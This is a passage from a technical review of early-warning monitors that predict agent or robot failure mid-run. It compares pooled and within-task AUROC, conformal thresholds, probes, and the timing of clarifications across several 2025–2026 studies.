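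cost per solved task with the alarm / cost without it = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

This is below 1 only when g is greater than m + r. For GPT-5.6 Luna on Verified, StopLoss avoided about 7% of the running costs, added 1.5% and lost 1% of the successes, so it slightly reduced the cost per solved task. Claude Opus 5, used as a monitor for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same benchmark, ranked failures much better, with an average AUROC of 0.75 among excerpts at similar levels of spending. It avoided 16% of the running costs, but its calls added 45%, so each solved task cost about a third more than with no monitor.

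The cost per solved task can fall even when an agent solves far fewer tasks. On Pro, StopLoss cut that cost by 24% for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the agent solved 104 tasks instead of 144.

The two GPT-5.6 Luna results also show that a monitor can have similar ranking scores on two benchmarks but very different false alarm rates. Its average AUROC was 0.622 on Verified and 0.614 on Pro, and the threshold was almost the same. Yet it wrongly stopped 1.0% of successful runs on Verified and 27.8% on Pro, against a target of 5%. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs give the monitor more chances to misfire. The median successful run took 13 steps on Verified and 16 on Pro, so it was checked three times on Verified and four times on Pro. One extra check is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the scores of successful runs had probably shifted as well.

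In individual cases, the monitor's score rose when the agent was visibly struggling but not when it was confidently wrong. The monitor stopped a run on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, after the agent had repeatedly tried to recover a stuck terminal, though the run would have succeeded if left alone. In a failed repair to sympy, the agent reported that its local tests passed and that it was ready to finish, and the score stayed well below the threshold.

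StopLoss correctly stopped only eight of GPT-5.6 Luna's 144 failing runs on Verified. It usually stopped those eight early, with a median of 64.5% of the run's cost still to come. Liang and colleagues' method only stops runs, while the related FailFast-RestartSmart can also restart them.

### A threshold that changes during the run

Robot monitors also face the problem of repeated checks, and they often make many more of them. Their scores may also rise during a normal run. One detector in *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) adds a new failure estimate to its score at every time step, so the score can only go up. A fixed threshold would then either stop good runs near the end, if set low, or miss early failures, if set high.

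Their solution is a threshold that varies with time, which they set by conformal prediction. This method compares a new run with earlier successful ones and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of scores. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, describe the construction in detail:

1. Collect successful runs, record the score at every time step, and split the runs into two groups.
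2. Average the scores of the first group at each time step. Call this average μ(t).
3. For each run in the second group, find its largest deviation from μ(t) at any time, measured in units of s(t). The function s(t) can be larger at times when scores normally vary more.
4. Choose a multiple k that is large enough to cover the desired share of these deviations.
5. Raise an alarm when a new run's score exceeds μ(t) + k × s(t).

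Suppose the second group has 19 runs and the operator accepts false alarms in 10% of successful runs. Then k is the second-largest of the 19 deviations. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it deviates by more than k is 2 in 20.

If k is 2, the threshold is 0.2 early in the run, when μ is 0.1 and s is 0.05, and 0.6 later, when μ is 0.4 and s is 0.1. A score of 0.3 therefore raises an alarm early in the run but is normal later. Because step 3 uses the largest deviation over the whole run, the 10% covers all the checks together.

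The chosen false-alarm rate is guaranteed only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. Gu and colleagues set their thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on unfamiliar ones, where false alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks. The number of calibration runs matters too. Römer and colleagues had only ten successful runs for each of their two real-world tasks. Even if all ten had gone into step 3, a new successful run would have had a 1 in 11 chance of deviating more than any of them, so ten runs are too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1%.

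The conformal guarantee is also weaker than the confidence bound Ruan and colleagues used for their gates. It holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce too many false alarms. When they compared the two methods at a single gate with a 95% target, the conformal threshold kept 93.3% of successful runs for Llama-3.2-3B and 94.0% for Qwen3-1.7B. The confidence bound kept at least 96.6% for every model but saved less computation.

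### What the robot alarms read

SAFE reads the activations in the last layer of a vision-language-action model (VLA). Gu and colleagues noticed that, in some simulated settings, failing runs of different tasks produced similar activations, so they trained one small network on several tasks and tested it on others. The network's AUROC on unfamiliar tasks averaged 0.78 in simulation but only 0.64 on a real robot arm.

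Römer and colleagues' method, FIPER, learns only from successful runs, so no one has to make a robot fail on purpose. It combines two measures, the first of which is how unfamiliar the scene is. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers on successful runs. When the two networks' outputs clearly differ, the scene is probably new.

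The other measure is how uncertain the robot is about its next motion. FIPER samples many action chunks from the same observation, divides the space of positions into cells, and calculates the entropy of the samples across those cells. If eight samples split evenly between two cells, say one for a left-hand route and one for a right-hand route, the entropy is 1 bit. If they land in eight different cells, it is 3 bits. So a robot with two good options looks less uncertain than one whose samples are scattered. Because a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, FIPER raises an alarm only when both measures, summed over a recent window, exceed their thresholds.

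*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) monitors the policy's predicted actions, without using images or activations. Consecutive action chunks overlap, so the policy predicts some motions twice. ActProbe measures how much the new prediction differs from the old one and how large the planned movements are. A small network combines these two numbers with the elapsed time and the task description into a score. ActProbe uses a single fixed threshold, set from the highest scores of successful runs, much as in StopLoss.

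All three detectors work from labels or data for whole runs. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) wanted a detector that can tell when a failure begins, so they watched simulated runs frame by frame and marked the moment when the robot first clearly strayed from its task. They also marked any recovery.

FailureSpot reads the same kind of activations as SAFE. The researchers first trained it on rough labels computed from irregularities in the action chunks, then on manual step-by-step labels for the runs where its predictions were least certain. This limited manual labeling to 15% of the runs from the training tasks.

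### Before the failure or during it

Gu and colleagues also had people mark when each failure happened, and SAFE often raised an alarm before that point. With the model π0-FAST on LIBERO's long tasks, it flagged 40% of the failures right after the first time step. The robot has hardly moved by then, so these alarms must be predictions.

Some of the remaining lead time may come from how annotators marked the failures. If a robot froze or kept missing an object, they marked the failure only after it had been stuck for a few seconds or had retried a few times. An alarm that sounded as soon as the robot froze would therefore appear to come before the failure. If a run looked fine but ran out of time, they marked the failure at the end.

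FIPER's timing depends on the threshold. Its best-known result used a simpler threshold without the conformal guarantee. The alarm came on average 30% of the way through the maximum run length, caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs. With the guaranteed band, the alarm came at 47%, caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successes. The first alarm was therefore earlier partly because its threshold was easier to trigger, which also produced more false alarms. Both times are measured from the start of the run, so they do not show whether anything had visibly gone wrong when the alarm came.

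Huang and colleagues state that ActProbe raises alarms before people can see a failure, but they give only examples and don't mark when failures occurred. Their main evidence is the AUROC in the first quarter of a run, which was between 0.71 and 0.76 on unfamiliar tasks. In a small test on a humanoid robot, ActProbe was correct in 11 of 24 runs, meaning that it flagged a failed run or stayed silent in a successful one. This was better than the two rival detectors, which were correct in five runs and one run, but slightly worse than the average of 12 expected from a coin toss.

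ActProbe's results with the model OpenVLA show that a detector can score almost perfectly over whole runs but much lower early on. On unfamiliar LIBERO tasks, its AUROC was 0.99 over whole runs, 0.81 over the first half and 0.73 over the first quarter. Even the 0.99 may be weak evidence that ActProbe recognises failure, because LIBERO ends a run when the robot succeeds and lets failed runs continue to the time limit. Gu and colleagues point out that a detector could therefore separate successful from failed runs perfectly by measuring only elapsed time. They removed this advantage by comparing runs of the same task at the same length.

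A detector can also have an excellent AUROC for single time steps and still raise frequent false alarms. If it wrongly flags only 1% of normal steps, a clean run of 300 steps will produce three alarms on average. An operator who has to answer each one needs to know the number of alarms per successful run, which AUROC does not provide.

Because Ma and colleagues had marked when failures occurred, they could test whether a detector correctly detects failure at a given moment. For the model π0 on unfamiliar tasks, FailureSpot's step-by-step AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the better version of SAFE and 0.55 for ActProbe. With OpenVLA, no detector exceeded 0.68, and SAFE did slightly better than FailureSpot.

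This test favours detectors over predictors. It counts every step before the marked failure as normal, so an alarm that correctly predicts a dropped cup ten seconds ahead counts as an error. This puts SAFE and ActProbe at a disadvantage, because their training labels included those ten seconds in the failure.

At FailureSpot's most accurate setting, the average alarm still came before the average marked failure, but some alarms could have come far too early and others too late. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues report a typical lead time in seconds, which an operator would need to judge whether a person could respond in time.

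## Testing whether the alarm reads the run or only the difficulty of the task

Researchers usually calculate an alarm's AUROC across runs of many different tasks. Some tasks are much harder than others, so an alarm can score well by recognising the hard ones, even if it detects nothing about how a particular run is going.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate the problem with two repairs to Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each repair ten times, solving the first nine times and the second only once. Now take a predictor that never sees a run. It gives every attempt at the first repair a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.9, which are the two failure rates. The ten failed and ten successful runs form 100 pairs:

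| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second repair | First repair | 81 | The failed run |
| Second repair | Second repair | 9 | Tie |
| First repair | First repair | 9 | Tie |
| First repair | Second repair | 1 | The successful run |

A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either repair, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. The scores identify the harder repair but can't be used to predict which attempts at the same repair will fail.

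The 0.90 is a pooled AUROC, and the 0.50 is a within-task AUROC, which compares only runs of the same task by the same model. They are related by

A(pooled) = w × A(within) + (1 − w) × A(cross)

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model, and A(cross) is the AUROC over all other pairs. In the example, w is 0.18 and A(cross) is 81/82, which gives 0.90 again.

With more tasks, w becomes tiny. For one model that attempted 500 coding tasks ten times each, only 0.07% of the pairs came from the same task. If a monitor's within-task AUROC rose from 0.5 to a perfect 1.0 and nothing else changed, the pooled AUROC would rise by about 0.0003. In practice, a monitor that detected failing runs would also rank many cross-task pairs correctly, so existing monitors may detect more than difficulty, but a high pooled AUROC can't show that they do.

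### Early monitors compared within a task

Measuring within-task AUROC requires repeated attempts, and at least one success and one failure on the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found four suitable collections of runs:

- SWE-agent: 80,036 coding runs by three Llama-3 models.
- SWE-rebench: 67,074 coding runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B.
- LiveClawBench: 6,834 runs by 17 models in ten domains.
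- Latent Programming Horizons: 10,000 coding runs by two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

Depending on the collection, a model had mixed results on 22–41% of the tasks it attempted.

As a benchmark for pure difficulty, the researchers used an "oracle" that scores each run by how often the same model failed in its other attempts at the task. They also built their own predictors from the agent's behaviour and text, and tested three monitors from other groups. They reconstructed Automata, which summarises a run as a path through a small set of states, and ran the released versions of EarlyEval and a monitor by Sunny Dubey. Some of the results were:

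| Monitor and runs | Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty oracle, SWE-agent | Other attempts | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Behaviour and text, SWE-agent | First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Behaviour and text, SWE-agent | First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Automata, SWE-agent | First turn | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| EarlyEval, SWE-rebench | Nothing from the run | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
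| EarlyEval, SWE-rebench | Whole run | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |

Early monitors mostly had a within-task AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55. On SWE-rebench, Dubey's monitor did not even detect difficulty in the first 30 steps, where its pooled AUROC was 0.44–0.55.

The oracle needs earlier attempts at the same task, which an operator may not have. A predictor that used only the text of the software issue and the name of the repository reached a pooled AUROC of 0.598 on SWE-agent. The first five turns of a run therefore added information. But the within-task score of 0.543 suggests that much of this information was about the task rather than the particular run. An agent's first searches can reveal that a repair is hard, whichever attempt it is on.

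When an operator has earlier attempts at a task, the current run adds little to the prediction. On LiveClawBench, past outcomes alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894, the complete current run alone gave 0.726, and the two together gave 0.923. The problem also occurs outside coding. On tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, a score based only on each task's failure rate could reach an AUROC of 0.94–0.98.

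### Whether the objection reaches hidden-state probes

Ruan and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.86 after a single round. As a precaution, they scored every run with a probe trained only on other tasks. This stops it from memorising the task, but the probe can still learn what hard tasks have in common. Their AUROC compares runs across tasks, and they give no within-task figure.

Another reason to doubt that most of the 0.86 comes from the run itself is that every attempt at a task has the same input before the first action. A probe that reads the activations at the end of that action can therefore distinguish two attempts only by what the agent has just written.

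Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested probes on the two models in Latent Programming Horizons, again keeping training and test tasks separate. The probes read activations from four layers after one, three, five and ten turns. Within-task AUROC averaged 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. For Laguna-XS.2, the test could rule out an AUROC above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal. The same activations predicted the length of the run so far and the repository almost perfectly. For Laguna-XS.2, three simple measures of length beat the best probe on pooled AUROC at every checkpoint, but performed at chance within a task.

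*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found the same pattern in a reasoning model. A probe on the first four tokens of the model's answers to maths problems had an AUROC of 0.849 when pooled across problems. Within individual problems, the same probe scored 0.496, measured on 22 problems that the model had attempted 256 times each. A probe trained to find differences within problems did slightly better from about the 32nd token, peaking at 0.556.

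Bulut also found three problems where failures were easy to spot from the start. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning. So attempts at the same task can show early signs of failure, but this was rare here.

An agent's stated confidence behaves similarly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to state, at every step, its chance of eventually completing the task. On simulated household tasks, training raised the first-step AUROC, pooled across tasks, from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, depending on which of four rewards was used. Among attempts at the same task, the AUROC remained statistically indistinguishable from chance. Training therefore helped the agent predict at the first step which tasks it would fail,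 but not which attempts at a given task. On text adventure games, however, training raised the first-step within-task AUROC by 0.265.

The objection therefore also applies to probes split by task, but nobody has yet shown how much of Ruan and colleagues' result it explains. Their agents were small models working on short tasks, and weaker agents' failures seem easier to predict within a task. Since they ran each task four or eight times, they could calculate that share without new runs.

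Their token savings are valid either way, because abandoning a run on a hopeless task saves tokens. But if the alarm detects only that the task is hard, restarting the same agent is unlikely to help, and a person who looks for a mistake that triggered the alarm may not find one.

### Choosing tasks or stopping runs

If most of the available information is about the task, an operator might do better to use it before a run starts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget, with the aim of solving as many different tasks as possible. A policy repeatedly chose a task, drew one of that task's recorded runs at random and deducted its tokens from the budget until the budget ran out.

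With a budget of two million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 53 of the 500 tasks by cycling through them. Ranking the tasks by expected successes per token, using Laguna-XS.2's success rates, raised this to about 167. A policy using Qwen's own true success rates solved 173. Laguna's rates worked well because the two models tended to succeed on the same tasks (correlation 0.86).

Stopping unpromising runs worked much less well. On 250 of Laguna-XS.2's tasks, the researchers used Automata to stop runs after five turns. This solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than allocating tokens by task, depending on the budget, and was no better than cycling through the tasks. Adding the monitor to the allocation policy reduced the total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, which could be chance.

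In simulations, a monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.93 for early stopping to help with a budget of five million tokens, and 0.84 with ten million. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens, perhaps because a small budget is better used on easy tasks, which have few failing runs to stop.

These thresholds do not apply to every use of an alarm. The allocation policy could skip hard tasks, whereas a user who needs one particular repair gains nothing if the agent does an easier one. The policies also used each task's average token use from the complete records, which an operator would not know in advance. The comparison counts only tokens and solved tasks, so an alarm that prompts a person to check a potentially harmful action could be worth having at a much lower AUROC.

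### Research agents that keep changing direction

Deep-research tasks, in which an agent searches the web to answer an obscure question, provide the clearest case of a signal that arrives late. *Last Step Matters* tested five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, on questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The researchers asked each model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step and calculated four other measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigned to its words.

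Halfway through a run, none of the five signals had a mean AUROC above 0.60. At the 90% mark, all were still below 0.70. At completion, the AUROC for stated confidence reached 0.85. Combining the signals in a classifier did not improve the results at any point. An alarm that flagged runs with stated confidence below 80 at the halfway mark would have been right 68% of the time, compared with 62% for an alarm that flagged every run.

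The researchers attribute this to "path switching", in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched first for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters who taught laureates, and then combined the clues. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 over these searches, but the last of them led to the right man. An agent's confidence during a search it soon drops is therefore weak evidence about whether its final answer will be correct.

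They detected switches by looking for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". Compared with human labels, this method made almost no false detections but missed about a quarter of the switches. Even so, it found at least one switch in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run, and in 69.7% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 36.9% of HLE runs.

Hard questions might cause both frequent switching and uninformative confidence. To check, the researchers divided GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions into three groups according to how many of eight attempts succeeded. They compared how informative confidence was just before the last switch and five steps after it. AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones. Difficulty alone therefore does not explain why confidence is more informative after the last switch. However,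 an observer cannot know during a live run whether a switch will be the last.

The wording of the confidence question could also have weakened the early signal. In the main experiments, the question was whether the next step would find useful information, not whether the final answer would be right. The researchers also tried two versions about the final answer and found the same pattern, but they used only one model and two of the benchmarks.

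Finally, they compared two ways of acting on low confidence. AUQ makes the agent stop and rethink whenever its confidence drops below 80% during a run. BrowseConf-Neg lets the agent finish, and if its final confidence is below 90%, the agent starts over with a warning that its previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten attempts in total. With two models on all three benchmarks, retrying after completion gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, and accuracy rose with each extra attempt.

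This supports retries for research questions but does not isolate the effect of timing, because the retrying agent also got a fresh start and information about an answer to avoid. Waiting until the end was safe only because searching the web changes nothing.

### Still open, or fixed but unreadable

An early monitor may score close to chance because the outcome is still open and no monitor could predict it. It may also score that way because it lacks the information or ability to detect an outcome that is already all but certain. An overseer needs to know which is true, because there may be nothing to warn about yet in the first case, while in the second the absence of a warning is falsely reassuring and a better monitor could help.

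Restarting runs from a saved prefix, as Shen and colleagues did, can show whether the alarm responds to the run or only to the difficulty of the task. If nearly all the continuations end the same way, the outcome is already fixed at that prefix, whatever the monitor's score.

The success rates of the continuations also set a ceiling on the monitor's AUROC. Suppose that, at step 5, half the runs of a task have a 90% chance of success and the other half a 10% chance. The arithmetic is the same as in the Django example, with prefixes in place of tasks, so even a monitor that measured these chances exactly would score 0.90. The ceiling would be 0.70 if the chances were 70% and 30%, and 0.50 if every run still had the same chance. A monitor that scores 0.55 therefore misses much of the available signal in the first case, but little or none in the last.

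In some cases, the outcome remains uncertain. Bulut took 148 cases in which a small reasoning model had succeeded in one, two or three of four attempts, and ran four more attempts in each. In 55 of them, the model succeeded in three to five of the eight attempts.

Bulut adds a control to the restart test by comparing continuations with fresh attempts that use the same total number of tokens. A continuation may succeed because less work remains, even if the prefix contains nothing special. Only one of 178 combinations of model and maths problem had a prefix with a large advantage that a fresh attempt with a moderate budget could not match.

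*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between failures due to unlucky sampling, which more attempts can fix, and structural failures, which are hard to fix by retrying. It tells them apart by how a problem's failed attempts are distributed, not by their text. A monitor that reads only one run does not have access to that distribution.

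For research agents, the question is still open because nobody restarted the runs from the middle. An agent that switches approaches often has not settled on one, but its outcome may still be nearly certain. On BrowseComp's hard questions, GLM-4.7 changed direction in 95% of runs and succeeded in fewer than 5%.

Stated confidence may also miss useful information. In a small experiment in the same study, a second model, GLM-5.1, checked the unfinished BrowseComp runs for signs such as repeated failed searches. Its AUROC at the halfway point was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. But repeated failed searches may simply indicate a hard question, and the researchers report no within-task figure.

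In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) provide stronger evidence that a run can contain detectable signs of its outcome. They generated 50 runs per task with three models and trained classifiers to separate successes from failures of the same task. The best classifier scored up to 0.95 when given the complete run, so successful and failed runs of the same task differ in their actions and observations by the time they end.

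Their main method, Precog-RM, needs only a few labelled runs of a new task. A network turns each run into a list of numbers and averages the lists for the successes and for the failures. It then predicts the outcome of a new run from which average is closer. For unfinished runs, it makes a prediction only when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise lets the run continue. With the threshold at 0.9, the results varied by benchmark:

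| Benchmark | Runs stopped early | Correct predictions among them | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 45% | 84% | 20% |
| BFCLv3 (calling software functions) | 37% | 90% | 16% |

On AgentClinic, where the agent plays a doctor, early predictions were close to chance at every threshold. Gill and colleagues point out that a model can often reach the diagnosis from its own medical knowledge, so the questions it asks the patient are little help in predicting whether it will be right. The outcome could plausibly be fixed but hard to predict from the agent's visible behavior, though only restarts could confirm this.

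These accuracy percentages are not comparable to AUROC, because always predicting the more common outcome would also be right more than half the time. The method also needs labelled successes and failures on the same task, which are readily available in reinforcement learning because an agent attempts each task many times. In one such experiment, a cautious setting cut training computation by 10% and left the trained agent's success rate at about 35%. A more aggressive setting cut computation by 47%, but the success rate fell to 32%, compared with 21% for the untrained agent.

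### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The strongest early results come from studies that pool runs from different tasks, and the weakest come from those that compare runs of the same task. The remaining differences seem to depend on the task, the agent and how far the run has progressed.

An agent that edits files may find it harder to change course than one that only searches. On TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line, half the runs in *Last Step Matters* contained a switch, and stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66–0.78 at the halfway point. This is consistent with commitment making failure easier to predict, but these figures are also pooled across tasks, so the confidence may only have reflected task difficulty. The near-chance within-task results from other coding benchmarks make this a serious possibility.

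Stronger agents seem to fail less predictably. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that within-task AUROC fell as capability rose (correlation −0.66), from 0.83 for the weakest model to below 0.50 for the two strongest. On SWE-agent, within-task AUROC after ten turns was 0.64 for the smallest Llama model and 0.57 for the largest. This may be because weak agents fail in obvious ways, such as repeating an invalid command, while strong agents make plausible mistakes. In *Last Step Matters*, by contrast, the largest and most successful model had the highest halfway AUROC, 0.67, but the other four showed no clear order and the scores were again pooled. If the within-task pattern holds, results from small models overstate how well an early alarm would work on current ones.

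What counts as early also depends on the length of the run. One round is at least a tenth of a WebShop run, but less than 3% of a 40-step coding run. In SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after the first turn to 0.60 after the tenth. This may be why FailFast-RestartSmart, which stops and restarts coding agents, raises no alarms in the first 20 steps. But waiting does not always help, as the behaviour-based predictors were still at chance after 20 turns on SWE-rebench.

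Checkpoints set as a fraction of the run are also a problem, because nobody knows a live run's final length. Automata's AUROC was 0.63 when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues stopped each run a quarter of the way through, but 0.57 when they stopped all runs after a similar fixed number of turns. Much of the difference came from the information that a fractional cutoff gives about the final length. *Last Step Matters* also uses fractions, so its halfway scores may be slightly too high, which would strengthen its main conclusion.

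### A checklist for a claimed early monitor

1. Did the developers run each task several times with the same agent and report within-task AUROC, with its margin of error and the number of tasks that had mixed results?
2. Does the monitor beat a predictor that has only the task description, the identity of the agent and any record of past attempts?
3. Do the checkpoints use steps or tokens counted from the start, and do later checkpoints cover the same runs as earlier ones?
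4. Are the agent's ability, the type of task and the length of the runs similar to those in the intended use?
5. If the early signal is weak, did anyone restart runs from the same prefixes to see whether the outcome was still open?
6. Does acting on the alarm achieve more than spending the same budget on better-chosen tasks or on retries after completion?
7. Do the labels cover the behaviour that worries the overseer, such as misconduct, or only failed tasks?

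## Timing a clarification

An early alarm is useful only if a correction can still help at that point. Researchers have tested this most directly with clarifications, which supply a fact missing from the agent's instructions. Gulati and colleagues removed such facts from tasks, then gave them to the agent at set points during the run.

### Supplying a missing fact partway through

Their 84 task variants lack one or more of four kinds of information:

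- Goal: what to deliver, such as a CSV file instead of a JSON file.
- Input: where to find the data, such as which database table holds the customer records.
- Constraint: a rule the result must follow, such as giving all figures in thousands.
- Context: background knowledge that the task assumes.

In some runs the agent had the full instructions, and in others it never got the missing fact. In the rest, a user message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" supplied the fact 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the way through. The agents could not ask questions, so the results do not depend on whether they noticed that a fact was missing. Each model attempted each variant three times under all seven conditions, for more than 6,000 runs in total.

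GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (short tasks with software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated company) and SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs). DeepSeek V3.2 worked only on MCP-Atlas. Each percentage is a share of the average number of actions the same model took with full instructions. On MCP-Atlas that average was between 6 and 20, so "10%" means after the first or second action.

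The score is pass@3. If a case is one model working on one variant, pass@3 is the share of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

### What the goal results imply about commitment

The value of information (VOI) is the improvement that comes from knowing a fact. When MCP-Atlas tasks lacked a goal, pass@3 was 0.80 with full instructions and 0.40 without the missing fact, so knowing the goal from the start was worth 0.40. In the model behind the earlier sales-report example, the fact is worth at most VOI(0) × (1 − C(t)) at step t, where C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depend on it. Gulati and colleagues did not measure C(t) directly, but rearranging the formula gives an upper limit for it:

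C(t) ≤ 1 − VOI(t) / VOI(0)

At the 30% point, for example, pass@3 was 0.50 and the goal was worth 0.10, a quarter of its original value, so at most 75% of the actions taken by then can have depended on the goal.

| Agent learned the goal at | pass@3 | Gain over never learning it | Share of the original value | Upper limit on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.38 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 25% | 0.75 |
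| 50% | 0.44 | 0.04 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.39 | −0.01 | none | 1 |
| 90% | 0.39 | −0.01 | none | 1 |

Only the first limit is informative, because from 30% onwards almost any degree of commitment fits the data. If the model is right, the agents had hardly begun to build on a wrong goal after one or two actions. We would expect the steep fall if agents quickly commit to a wrong goal, but it could also happen if few actions depended on the goal and the agents handled a late message badly.

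A second measurement casts some doubt on the model. Gulati and colleagues measured what share of the actions taken before the message were absent from runs with full instructions. On MCP-Atlas, across all four kinds of information, the share was 38% when the message came at the 10% point and 53% when it came at the 90% point. If 38% of the early actions had been irreversible commitments, a message at the 10% point could have recovered at most 62% of the value. A message about the goal recovered 95%, so many of these actions were probably harmless or easy to redo.

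Late messages may have failed simply because the agent had already finished. One task was to provide data in a format suitable for spreadsheets, and by the 90% point all the models had delivered the wrong format.

The sample is also small, since the goal results on MCP-Atlas cover 18 cases, which could represent as few as five variants. Successes fell from 14 at the 10% point to 9 at the 30% point, and the gain of 0.04 at the halfway point is less than one case.

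### Where the headline claims go too far

According to the paper's abstract, information about the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run, while information about inputs stays useful until about halfway. It also states that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The detailed results support the first claim only on MCP-Atlas, and they contradict the last one:

| Benchmark and missing fact | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
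|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
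| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the input at the 30% or 50% point improved pass@3 by only 0.03, equivalent to less than one of the 28 cases. Input information lost its value sooner than goal information there. It kept about half its value at the 10% point and an eighth at the 30% point, while goal information kept 95% and 25%.

Late information helped a great deal on SWE-Bench Pro. Learning the goal at the 90% point raised pass@3 from 0.46 to 0.71, and learning a constraint at the same point raised it from 0.56 to 0.68. Of the 22 results for the 70% and 90% points across all benchmarks and kinds of information, twelve were better than never supplying the fact, four were equal and six were worse. The largest shortfall was 0.20, which amounts to one case out of five.

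Software repairs may allow late corrections because an agent can usually revise an edit. But some of the "late" messages on SWE-Bench Pro were not late, because where a model took only one action on average, all five messages came after that action. Some early messages may have worked better than full instructions because a separate message made the fact more prominent. The experiment did not include irrelevant messages sent at the same times, so part of the benefit could come from the interruption itself, which may prompt the agent to check its work.

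The results on TheAgentCompany show little about timing, because the agents failed most of its tasks even with full instructions. Yet they are the main evidence for another of the paper's claims, that timing effects depend mostly on the task and not on the model. The models' success on each variant was strongly correlated (0.78–0.87), but this could happen even if timing had no effect, because the same tasks could be easy for all the models.

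Gulati and colleagues also tested for a point of no return, the latest time at which supplying the missing fact gave a statistically significant improvement. They found one only for goals and constraints whose absence makes the task fail, both at 30% of the way through. The samples were small, so the lack of a significant benefit later is weak evidence that there was none.

### When agents ask

An agent that notices missing information can ask for it. In another 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, Gulati and colleagues let the models ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to ask for it, so they would probably ask less often without that prompt.

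Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents asked their questions too late for information about goals to help. That conclusion depends on the MCP-Atlas results, because the timing of goal information made no clear difference on TheAgentCompany. Asking more often was not associated with more success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%.

Newer models have replaced all three, and some of them ask early. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, real business problems in areas such as logistics and manufacturing. A simulated client answered their questions throughout. Depending on the model, agents asked 87–98% of their questions before writing any code to solve the problem.

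Later questions were rare but sometimes more productive. When Tencent's Hy4 preview had a complete solution that had not yet passed its own checks, 71% of its questions led to a confirmed fix. For questions asked before any coding, the rate was 11–37% across models. The comparison favours late questions because Wang and colleagues counted a fix only if there was a concrete problem to solve, which a routine early question about the rules doesn't have. Still, some gaps become visible only once the agent has something to test.

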